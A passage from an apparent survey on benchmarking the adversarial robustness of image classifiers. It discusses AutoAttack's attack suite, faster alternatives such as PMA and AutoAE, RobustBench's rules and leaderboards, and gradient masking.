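| Bilateral | 82.2% | 77.6% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| Instance-adaptive | 87.1% | 81.8% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 81.8% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| Customised | 88.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

Averaged over the 110 attacks, customised adversarial training looks 4.7 points more robust than standard adversarial training, but it is 0.1 points less robust in the worst case. The average ranks models in almost the same order as accuracy on unaltered images, because most of the attacks are weak and leave most predictions unchanged.

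Adding weak attacks can make a model look more robust when its accuracy is averaged across attacks. When Xia and colleagues went from the five cross-entropy attacks to all 110, average accuracy for standard adversarial training rose from 70.1% to 77.6%, while worst-case accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.5%.

They also ran 660 attacks that covered ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets and small pixel displacements, and no defence kept more than 0.9% accuracy in the worst case. This figure is low mainly because the attacks were allowed more kinds of change, so it is not a better estimate of the same quantity.

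### Running the attacks as a cascade

Once one attack has broken an image, the others can't change its result. AutoAttack therefore runs its members in a fixed order and passes only the surviving images to the next. If cⱼ is the cost of attack j for each image and sⱼ is the share of images that remain after it, the average cost per image is at most

c₁ + s₁ · c₂ + s₂ · c₃ + s₃ · c₄

AutoAttack uses about 200 queries per image for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 1,800 for the targeted version, 2,727 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. If the first attack broke every image, the test would need only 200 queries per image instead of 9,727.

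Weak models therefore take fewer queries to test, and evaluation takes more as defences improve. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured 6,683 queries per image on a model with 67.8% robust accuracy and 1,766 on one with 13.7%. Square Attack accounted for 3,393 of the 6,683 queries, or almost exactly 5,000 for each surviving image.

The order of the attacks affects how much compute they take but not the score, as long as each attack starts from the original image and makes its random choices independently. An attack that breaks many images with little compute should go early. If Square Attack went first, it could use up to 5,000 queries on an image that Auto-PGD would have broken with 200.

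The order of the attacks affects how much each one appears to contribute. An attack near the end runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, so a low success rate there does not mean it is weak. DEEPSEC made a similar mistake by comparing success rates measured on different sets of images. It reported 39% for a one-step attack and 16.3% for its stronger, iterative version. Carlini points out that the 39% came from only 134 images, which had already fooled an undefended model, while the 16.3% came from all 1,000. The iterative attack fooled the defended model on about 163 images and the one-step attack on about 52.

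### What diversity buys

The attacks in a suite should fail on different models. Croce and Hein measured this by finding the model on which each attack fell furthest short of the suite's best attack.

| Member | Model where it did worst | Accuracy it left | Accuracy the best member left | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89 |
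| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70 |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 59 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | under 12 |

If an evaluator can run only one of the four attacks, targeted DLR is the best choice because its worst error is far smaller than the others'. But that error, nearly 12 points, is still larger than most of the differences between published defences. On every model where one attack failed badly, another worked.

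Using diverse attacks also helps when one attack is clearly the best. Square Attack was far more effective than the others on Xiao and colleagues' model, but the gradient-based attacks broke 194 images that it had missed, bringing the model's robust accuracy under the whole suite down to 18.50%.

Adding an attack that resembles one already in the suite lowers scores much less. When Xie, Zheng and colleagues added PGD with cross-entropy to their own attack, which already uses a cross-entropy term, the scores of ten CIFAR-10 models fell by at most 0.03 points, far less than the largest drop from adding targeted Auto-PGD.

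### Can AutoAttack drop some of its members?

Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran an ablation study to measure what each attack in AutoAttack contributes. They added the attacks one at a time, in the usual order, and tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the models were adversarially trained, and the fourth was a sparse network that relies on masked gradients. The table gives the robust accuracy at 8/255 after each addition, with the average queries per image in brackets.

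| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | + targeted Auto-PGD | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% (196) | 67.8% (1,440) | 67.8% (3,290) | 67.8% (6,683) |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% (186) | 58.6% (1,260) | 58.6% (2,859) | 58.6% (5,791) |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0% (195) | 58.1% (1,261) | 58.0% (2,844) | 58.0% (5,746) |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 34.4% (142) | 23.3% (610) | 23.3% (1,210) | 13.7% (1,766) |

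On the three adversarially trained models, the two versions of Auto-PGD broke nearly all the images that were broken, using about 22% of the queries. FAB broke one additional image on one model, and Square Attack broke none. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, neither broke any additional images. But on the sparse network, Square Attack lowered the score by almost 10 points.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack are mostly overhead for models that don't mask their gradients. The conclusion is convincing for Square Attack but hard to act on, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, and running Square Attack is one way to find out.

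A sample would be enough for this check. On the WideResNet, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would leave about 6,780 survivors, and Square Attack would need 34 million queries to try them all. Trying a random 500 would take at most 2.5 million. If Square Attack could break 1% of the survivors, the chance that a sample of 500 contained no breakable image would be 0.7%. An evaluator who found one could then run the attack on the rest.

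The case against FAB is weaker than the table suggests. The study always ran FAB after targeted Auto-PGD, so the results show only that FAB adds little after that attack, not that it is weak on its own. On Kim and Wang's model, FAB was slightly stronger than targeted Auto-PGD. A test on 1,000 images also can't reliably detect gains of a few hundredths of a point, and many differences between leading suites are that small.

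The study also tested the effect of random starting points and of averaging gradients over random transformations of the image. On the three adversarially trained models, neither changed the full suite's ℓ∞ score by more than 0.2 points.

### A stronger single attack

An evaluator could instead replace several attacks in the suite with one better attack. One candidate is the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), an untargeted attack by Xie, Zheng and colleagues that nearly matched AutoAttack's scores. It optimizes one part of the margin between probabilities for the first 25 steps and the whole margin for the remaining 75. When they split the same 100 steps into five shorter runs, the attack was 0.2 to 0.5 points weaker on all six models they tried.

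PMA is fast enough to make much larger tests practical. Xie, Zheng and colleagues built CC1M, a set of a million web images, from a public collection of captioned pictures. They removed placeholders, icons and unusual images, then attacked the five leading ImageNet models on RobustBench. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the test measures "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack can't change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

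Relative robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M, a set of a million web images. Much of the fall may be because many of the web images don't clearly show any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the model's original prediction is close to a guess and a small perturbation can easily change it. Xie, Zheng and colleagues take the fall as a sign that small tests hide much of the models' vulnerability. But the size of the test set can't explain a fall of 40 points, because a random sample of a few thousand images would give nearly the same result as the full million.

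The experiment is better evidence about the attacks. On a sample of 10,000 CC1M images, PMA and AutoAttack gave these results, in percent relative robustness:

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| Mixed classifier | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

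PMA stayed within 0.8 points of AutoAttack on images unlike those the models were trained on. For Swin-B, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. If those times are for the sample, the full million images would take about 20 hours per model with PMA and 26 days with AutoAttack. This fits the paper's estimate that AutoAttack would have needed several months for the whole experiment.

They also ran the opposite test, a cascade of PMA and 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of the models, and 0.99 points lower on the tenth, which mixes two classifiers. The last twelve attacks in the cascade lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.05 points on the nine models and by 0.51 points on the mixed one.

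This is reassuring about the nine ordinary models, although all 17 attacks use gradients and could miss the same errors. The mixed classifier's score was still falling after five attacks, so more errors probably remain.

### Spending the budget adaptively

AutoAttack uses the most computation on images it never breaks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) proposes a method meant to reduce this computation. The method learns which starting directions work on each model instead of choosing them at random. It also stops attacking images that seem hard to break and gives their share of the iterations to more promising ones. Images it stops attacking still count as robust, so the score is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

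The paper tested this on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models, measuring computation in forward and backward passes, and presents the method as more efficient and more reliable than AutoAttack. It did less well when Xie, Zheng and colleagues limited it to 100 steps. On five CIFAR-10 models, it left robust accuracy 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than PMA did with the same number of steps. (They tested seven models, but the results for the other two are identical to each other and look like a copying error.) The method's main strength is moving a large budget between images, so the limit puts it at a disadvantage, and the comparison shows only that PMA is the better choice for a very short test.

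### Building a suite automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by judgement. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, describe a program, AutoAE, that chooses them by measurement. It starts with an empty suite. At each step, it adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most new images per iteration:

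gain = [ Q(suite with the new attack) − Q(suite) ] / t

Here Q is the share of images that the suite breaks and t is the number of iterations that the new attack uses.

Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 100 images in 100 iterations and 34 in 200 iterations, and attack B breaks 40 in 500 iterations. AutoAE starts with the short version of A because it breaks the most images per iteration (0.3), even though B breaks more in total. Suppose B would then break 12 of the remaining images, or 0.024 per iteration. The longer version of A would break only 4 more, or 0.020 per iteration, so AutoAE adds B next. If it later adds the longer version of A, it removes the short one, which is now redundant.

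Finding the best possible suite is NP-hard, but this greedy method has a guarantee because attacks have diminishing returns. If a new attack would add an image to a large suite, it would also add that image to any smaller suite contained in it, so adding an attack later never increases its gain.

Let T be the total number of iterations in the finished suite, and let Δ be the gap between the current success rate and the best that any suite could reach in T iterations. Adding all of the best suite's attacks now would close the gap, with an average gain of at least Δ/T per iteration. At least one of those attacks gains at least this average, and because of diminishing returns, it would gain at least as much if added before the others. A greedy step of t iterations therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − t/T. When the steps add up to T, less than 1/e of the original gap is left, so the greedy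 suite breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible suite.

This guarantee is loose because if the ideal suite broke half the images, the greedy one might break only 32%, a difference of 18 points in a field where tenths of a point matter. It also covers only the candidate attacks, the model and the images used to build the suite. The evidence that AutoAE's suites work on other models is experimental.

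Liu and colleagues built one suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two older adversarially trained models. They limited each suite to 1,000 iterations. The ℓ∞ suite had four attacks and the ℓ2 suite had three, and both included Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR and MultiTargeted. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

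The suites matched or beat the existing ones on 44 of the 45 models and set a new lowest score on 29. The improvements were small. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than under AutoAttack.

One of AutoAE's rivals, Composite Adversarial Attack, runs attacks in sequence, each starting from the altered image the previous one produced. The changes accumulate, so the program has to bring them back within the budget. AutoAE starts every attack from the original image. Building its suites took roughly half as much computing time as searching for a good sequence.

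Liu and colleagues left Square Attack out of the candidates AutoAE could choose from. AutoAE probably wouldn't have chosen it anyway, because neither model used to build the suites seems to mask its gradients, so a slow black-box attack would have gained little per iteration. Choosing attacks by their measured gain gives an efficient suite for models like the ones used to build it, but can leave out attacks that are needed for models with other failures, such as masked gradients.

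### A search through 576 attacks

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) asked whether any single attack is best everywhere. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the norm, the optimiser and the use of a random start. Recombining the parts gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these against ordinary and adversarially trained models on seven datasets, including network traffic, phishing sites and malware.

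Their budget counts time as well as the size of the change:

B = ‖δ‖ + θ · (computing time)

A larger θ describes an attacker in more of a hurry. The Pareto Ensemble Attack is the curve showing the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget. An attack is good by this standard if its curve stays close to the ensemble curve at every budget.

No attack matched the combined curve throughout. An attack that did well for one norm often did poorly for another, and results on CIFAR-10 didn't predict those on any other dataset. On MNIST with an ℓ2 budget, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against the adversarially trained one, so attacks chosen by testing on undefended models may work poorly against defended ones.

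Some of Sheatsley and colleagues' findings conflict with the reasoning behind AutoAttack. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of their comparisons, whereas Croce and Hein found DLR much stronger on average. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did well because the model had been trained against attacks that used it. Their measure also covers performance over the whole range of budgets, and they averaged over many unusual combinations of attack components. Croce and Hein's test of 43 defences at the budgets evaluators use is better evidence for choosing a suite.

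The Pareto Ensemble Attack is useful for comparing other attacks but impractical as a suite, because computing it requires running all 576 attacks. It is also weaker than its name suggests, because at each budget it uses only the single attack that leaves the model with the lowest overall accuracy. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the attacks within that budget fools the model would give an accuracy at least as low. The 576 include no targeted or gradient-free attacks, two of the kinds that matter most in AutoAttack.

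### Does anything replace AutoAttack?

The practical alternatives compare with AutoAttack as follows. A positive difference means that the alternative left robust accuracy higher and so found fewer errors.

| Alternative | Models compared | Cost | Difference from AutoAttack in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Auto-PGD attacks only | 3 adversarially trained | 22% of the queries | 0 to +0.1 |
| Both Auto-PGD attacks only | 1 with masked gradients | 35% of the queries | +9.6 |
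| PMA | 29 | 3% of the time | −0.03 to +0.37 |
| PMA with targeted Auto-PGD | 29 | 25% of the time | −0.15 to −0.02 |
| Adaptive Auto Attack, short run | 5 | 100 steps | +0.5 to +1.6 |
| AutoAE | 10 highest-ranked on CIFAR-10 | At most 1,000 iterations | −0.09 to −0.01 |

For adversarially trained image classifiers, PMA with targeted Auto-PGD is the better suite because it is stronger and faster. PMA alone is good enough for routine checks during development.

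Like MALT, both depend entirely on gradients, so neither is a safe replacement when testing an unfamiliar defence. Adding Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, on a sample of the inputs that survive would fix the most obvious weakness and keep most of the saving in computation, though none of these papers tested that combination.

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used the original four attacks on 1,024 images and attributed their popularity to their fixed settings and diversity. Researchers also have AutoAttack scores for many earlier models, so an improvement of a tenth of a point is a weak reason to give up that comparison.

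Much larger improvements come from fitting the attack to the defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that assembles a new attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had argued that adapting attacks to defences can't be automated, after they broke thirteen defences by hand and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. The program's results show that some of this work can be automated, but it can only combine the parts its designers gave it.

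## How are attack suites used to benchmark defences?

A suite with fixed settings lets one team test many defences in the same way. Croce and Hein did this in 2020 for 49 deterministic models from recent papers, meaning models that always give the same output for the same input. Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Four of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

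| Model | Reported | Under AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |

Only Qin and colleagues' score held up. They had tested their model with 180 restarts of a 200-iteration PGD attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

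The new scores also changed the defences' ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported score fell to 17th place and the runner-up to 22nd. Mądry and colleagues' model rose from 17th to 10th, because seven defences with higher reported scores ranked below it under AutoAttack. Drops of 30 points almost certainly reflect weak attacks in the original tests, but small differences may have other causes, because some of the original papers used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models.

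### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. It tests every model on a leaderboard under the same norm and budget. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. These involve no attacker, and the score is an average over types of corruption.

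Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- **The gradients are not zero in general.** A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks can't make progress. The evaluator then needs either a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or an attack built for that defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **The output is deterministic.** Randomness makes gradients noisy and weakens standard attacks. A random model may also get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
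- **Making a prediction involves no optimisation loop.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for each image, and computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

All three rules exist because defences that break them often make attacks harder without removing the errors. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather exclude some defences than publish badly inflated scores. This seems the right choice for a ranking that relies on one standard suite. However, readers cannot judge a defence's quality from its absence, since some randomised defences come with proofs of robustness.

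### How a new defence gets its score

A team that has trained a new CIFAR-10 model to resist ℓ∞ attacks can submit it to RobustBench. The team first runs the benchmark's evaluation program, which measures ordinary accuracy on the 10,000 test images, runs AutoAttack and writes both results to a file. It then submits the model through the project's GitHub page, with details such as the architecture, any additional training data and the robust accuracy reported in its paper. The paper must be public, though a preprint is enough, and the team must give the maintainers the trained weights.

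The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove the model later. Croce and colleagues list a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter with a reported score of 58% and an AutoAttack score of 53.42%.

The leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure after adding any other attacks people have tried. It ranks models by the best known figure. If the new model still classifies 6,612 images correctly under AutoAttack, it scores 66.12% on both measures, which would have put it 12th in April 2026. If another researcher then submits an attack that makes the model misclassify five more images, its best known accuracy falls to 66.07% and it drops to 13th, while its AutoAttack score stays the same.

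RobustBench's AutoAttack column compares all models under the same test. Its "best known" column can give a tighter bound on a model's robust accuracy, but some models have faced more additional attacks than others, and a model that nobody has studied further keeps its AutoAttack score. RobustBench also flags models for which AutoAttack's result looks unreliable.

The top-ranked model can change depending on whether models are ranked by the AutoAttack column or the best known accuracy column. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column alone, and versions of one method, MeanSparse, came first on all four leaderboards he studied. None of them is first by best known accuracy.

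### The standings

On 2 April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, listed there as from 2018, had 44.04%. The CIFAR-100 figures below are from RobustBench on 3 April 2026, and the other two rows are from the project's documentation.

| Leaderboard | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | An early entry |
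|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.68% | 73.71% | 44.04% (2018) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 69.24% (2019) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.22% | 42.66% | 28.42% (2019) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.62% | 59.68% | 29.22% (2019) |

The top of the leaderboard has not changed for some time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks. In July, Bunzel found that the newest of the 186 models he took from RobustBench was from 2024.

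The project's tables may omit stronger models, because a model appears only if someone adds it. Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large network on a web-scale image collection and beat the previous ImageNet record for ℓ∞ robustness by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. Their model isn't in the project's ImageNet table, where first and 17th place are less than 11.4 points apart.

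### What drove the gains

The best CIFAR-10 entries still use adversarial training. The largest change has been in how many images they train on. Several entries use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with different additional images:

| Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 65.87% |
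| 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 70.69% |

These models differ in other ways too, but the first and third both come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. In that paper, training with extra real images added 8.7 points. With those images, replacing a much smaller network with WideResNet-70-16 added only another 3.1 points.

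The 37 highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models all depend on additional real or synthetic images. The best model without them ranks 38th, with 58.09% robust accuracy. The original training set alone was therefore enough for about 14 of the 30 points gained between the 2018 model and the current leader. The leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't count synthetic images, so the leader is marked as using no extra data even though it used 300 million of them.

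On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's study used no additional data, so the gains there came mostly from other sources. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to the training scheme and small changes to the architecture made a large difference. The most important architectural change replaced the single layer that cuts an image into patches with a short stack of convolutional layers. Robust accuracy on RobustBench also rises with model size, from 49.46% for the smallest of their four modified ConvNeXt networks to 57.70% for the largest.

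### What a rank means

The known attacks have fooled a higher-ranked model on fewer test images at one perturbation budget, but the order can change at another budget, and the higher-ranked model may not be better overall. The fifth and sixth models on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard have robust accuracies of 38.77% and 38.72%, a difference of five images, but the sixth classifies 85.21% of unaltered images correctly and the fifth only 72.58%. Most users would prefer the sixth if its robustness score is right. That score may be too high, because the model combines several networks, and attacks on one such mixed classifier were still finding new errors after AutoAttack had finished.

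Many ranks depend on very small differences. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, so the leader's 0.12-point lead over the next model amounts to six images. If the two models' results differed on 500 images, chance alone would typically change the lead by about 22 images. The 63rd model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 0.06 points ahead of the 64th, but its entry uses a perturbation budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

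Scores from other papers are harder to compare with those on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three attacks and a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and reports that this made its scores about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. Six models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score between 57.58% and 58.04%, so a difference of half a point could move a model past all of them.

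A low-ranked model can also have much better evidence for its robust accuracy than the leader. The model ranked 92nd on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proof that it is at least 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points, whereas the leader's 73.71% is only an upper bound.

The leaderboard also omits the loss in ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of exactly the same architecture and found that the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These differences are estimates, because many of the undefended scores came from other papers with different training recipes, but they are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model.

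### A ceiling below 100%

The paper behind the current CIFAR-10 leader also asks how much further the score can rise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted an equation for the loss:

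L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the loss cannot fall below E. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fitted equation accurately predicted the loss on images from two generators that were not used in the fit.

The equation also showed that the previous leading model was too large for the computation used to train it. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest model used more computation and reached 73.71%.

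They predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their best model, which needed somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. It also assumes that the method stays the same, so a better architecture or training algorithm could change it.

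Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the images to find the source of the floor. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including the 632 it got wrong without any attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these 2,629 images. If people classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

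An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made the image look like another class. For example, one picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify.

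This contradicts the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. If people see a deer in an attacked picture of a horse, "deer" is a reasonable answer, yet the benchmark counts it as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Removing invalid adversarial examples may overstate a model's robustness. AutoAttack stops at the first change that fools the model, so if that change is invalid, the attack may miss a valid one for the same image. Testing this would require an attack that searches only for changes that preserve the image's label, which Bartoldson and colleagues recommend developing.

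The human study had only three participants, all from the research team. They misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images even without the attack's changes, so the attack didn't cause every human error. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, because the invalid images came from attacking one particular model. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as models become more robust. The study is still good evidence that 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget.

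### Does the benchmark resemble real threats?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple program can detect them. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure the patterns of different frequencies in an image, and a standard classifier then decides whether someone has altered it. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and counted how often an attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector:

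| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled it and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

They also object to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. On small versions of ImageNet, increasing the image width from 32 to 64 pixels reduced the share of AutoAttack's images that escaped the same detector from 11% to 4.33%. DeepFool's share fell only from 53% to 48%. They conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical systems, which usually use larger ones.

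The comparison favours the two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, because a tiny change is enough to fool an undefended network, while AutoAttack can use the whole budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect. But the experiment didn't include a model like those on RobustBench, which are much harder to fool, so any successful attack on them has to make larger changes.

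None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector either. An attacker who knew about it could look for changes that fool both programs, so these results don't show that it would stop a determined attacker. The detector's accuracy figures also imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, assuming the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones. The escape rate doesn't include these false alarms, which would be a serious problem in a system that is rarely attacked.

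Lorenz and colleagues' results show that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed. But RobustBench measures whether a classifier makes errors within a given perturbation budget, and for that purpose, using the whole budget is an advantage.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers, most of them without adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced nearly all of the undefended models to below 10% accuracy. Scores that low can't distinguish between the models, so the study relied mainly on the one-step attack and PGD. Using AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would have been better, since a model may score well against a weaker attack merely because its adversarial examples are harder to find.

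Like Carlini and colleagues, Croce and colleagues accept that ℓp robustness is not enough on its own, and they warn that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy. They defend the benchmark partly because robust models have other uses, citing work in which ℓp robustness helped with transfer learning, made models easier to interpret, and helped them resist kinds of change not seen in training.

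Their data give mixed support for that last benefit. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, an undefended model averages 73.46% accuracy, while three models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard average between 76.78% and 82.82%. But in the heaviest fog, the undefended model scored 74.4% on a sample of 1,000 images, and three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. On corrupted ImageNet images, an undefended ResNet-50 averages 39.48% and a larger adversarially trained network averages 36.09%.

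## When does a standard suite overstate robustness, and what corrects it?

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, four models have a best known robust accuracy more than two points below their AutoAttack score. All four contain a component that ordinary networks lack. Additional attacks have lowered the other models' scores by at most 0.37 points. Researchers may have tried harder to break these four models, but the added components also seem to have made AutoAttack's gradients less useful.

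### Gradient masking

A masked gradient may be zero, as with cross-entropy on a model with very large logits. It may also vary at random, or be accurate only over a tiny distance. Xiao and colleagues deliberately created the last problem with k-Winners-Take-All, a replacement for ReLU that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose k is 2 and a layer's values are (5, 3.01, 3, 1). The output is (5, 3.01, 0, 0). If a slight change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the output jumps to (5, 0, 3.02, 0). The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it is calculated with the two winners held fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss close to an image, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the plot covered changes to the image of no more than 0.1%.

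Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, mainly through Square Attack. Croce and colleagues then increased the number of Square Attack runs from one to 30, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Tramèr and colleagues used a more intensive attack on two other k-Winners-Take-All networks. At each step, they estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, compared with reported scores of 13.1% and 50.0%. This attack needs at least two million passes through the model for each image, about 200 times AutoAttack's maximum. The adversarially trained network was also much less robust than it would have been with adversarial training but without k-Winners-Take-All, probably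 because masked gradients had weakened the attacks it trained on.

This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack. Square Attack barely lowers robust accuracy further on most models, so if the drop exceeds 0.2 points, or 20 images in 10,000, the software warns that the score may be unreliable, and the leaderboard flags the model. On k-Winners-Take-All, the drop was more than 10 points.

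A familiar method can also mask gradients by accident. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing tool, describes 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES did so under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness.

### Non-differentiable parts and BPDA

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A pixel of 100 becomes 96, and so would 99 or 101, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. But raising the pixel to 105 makes it round to 112, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can change the classifier's input by 16.

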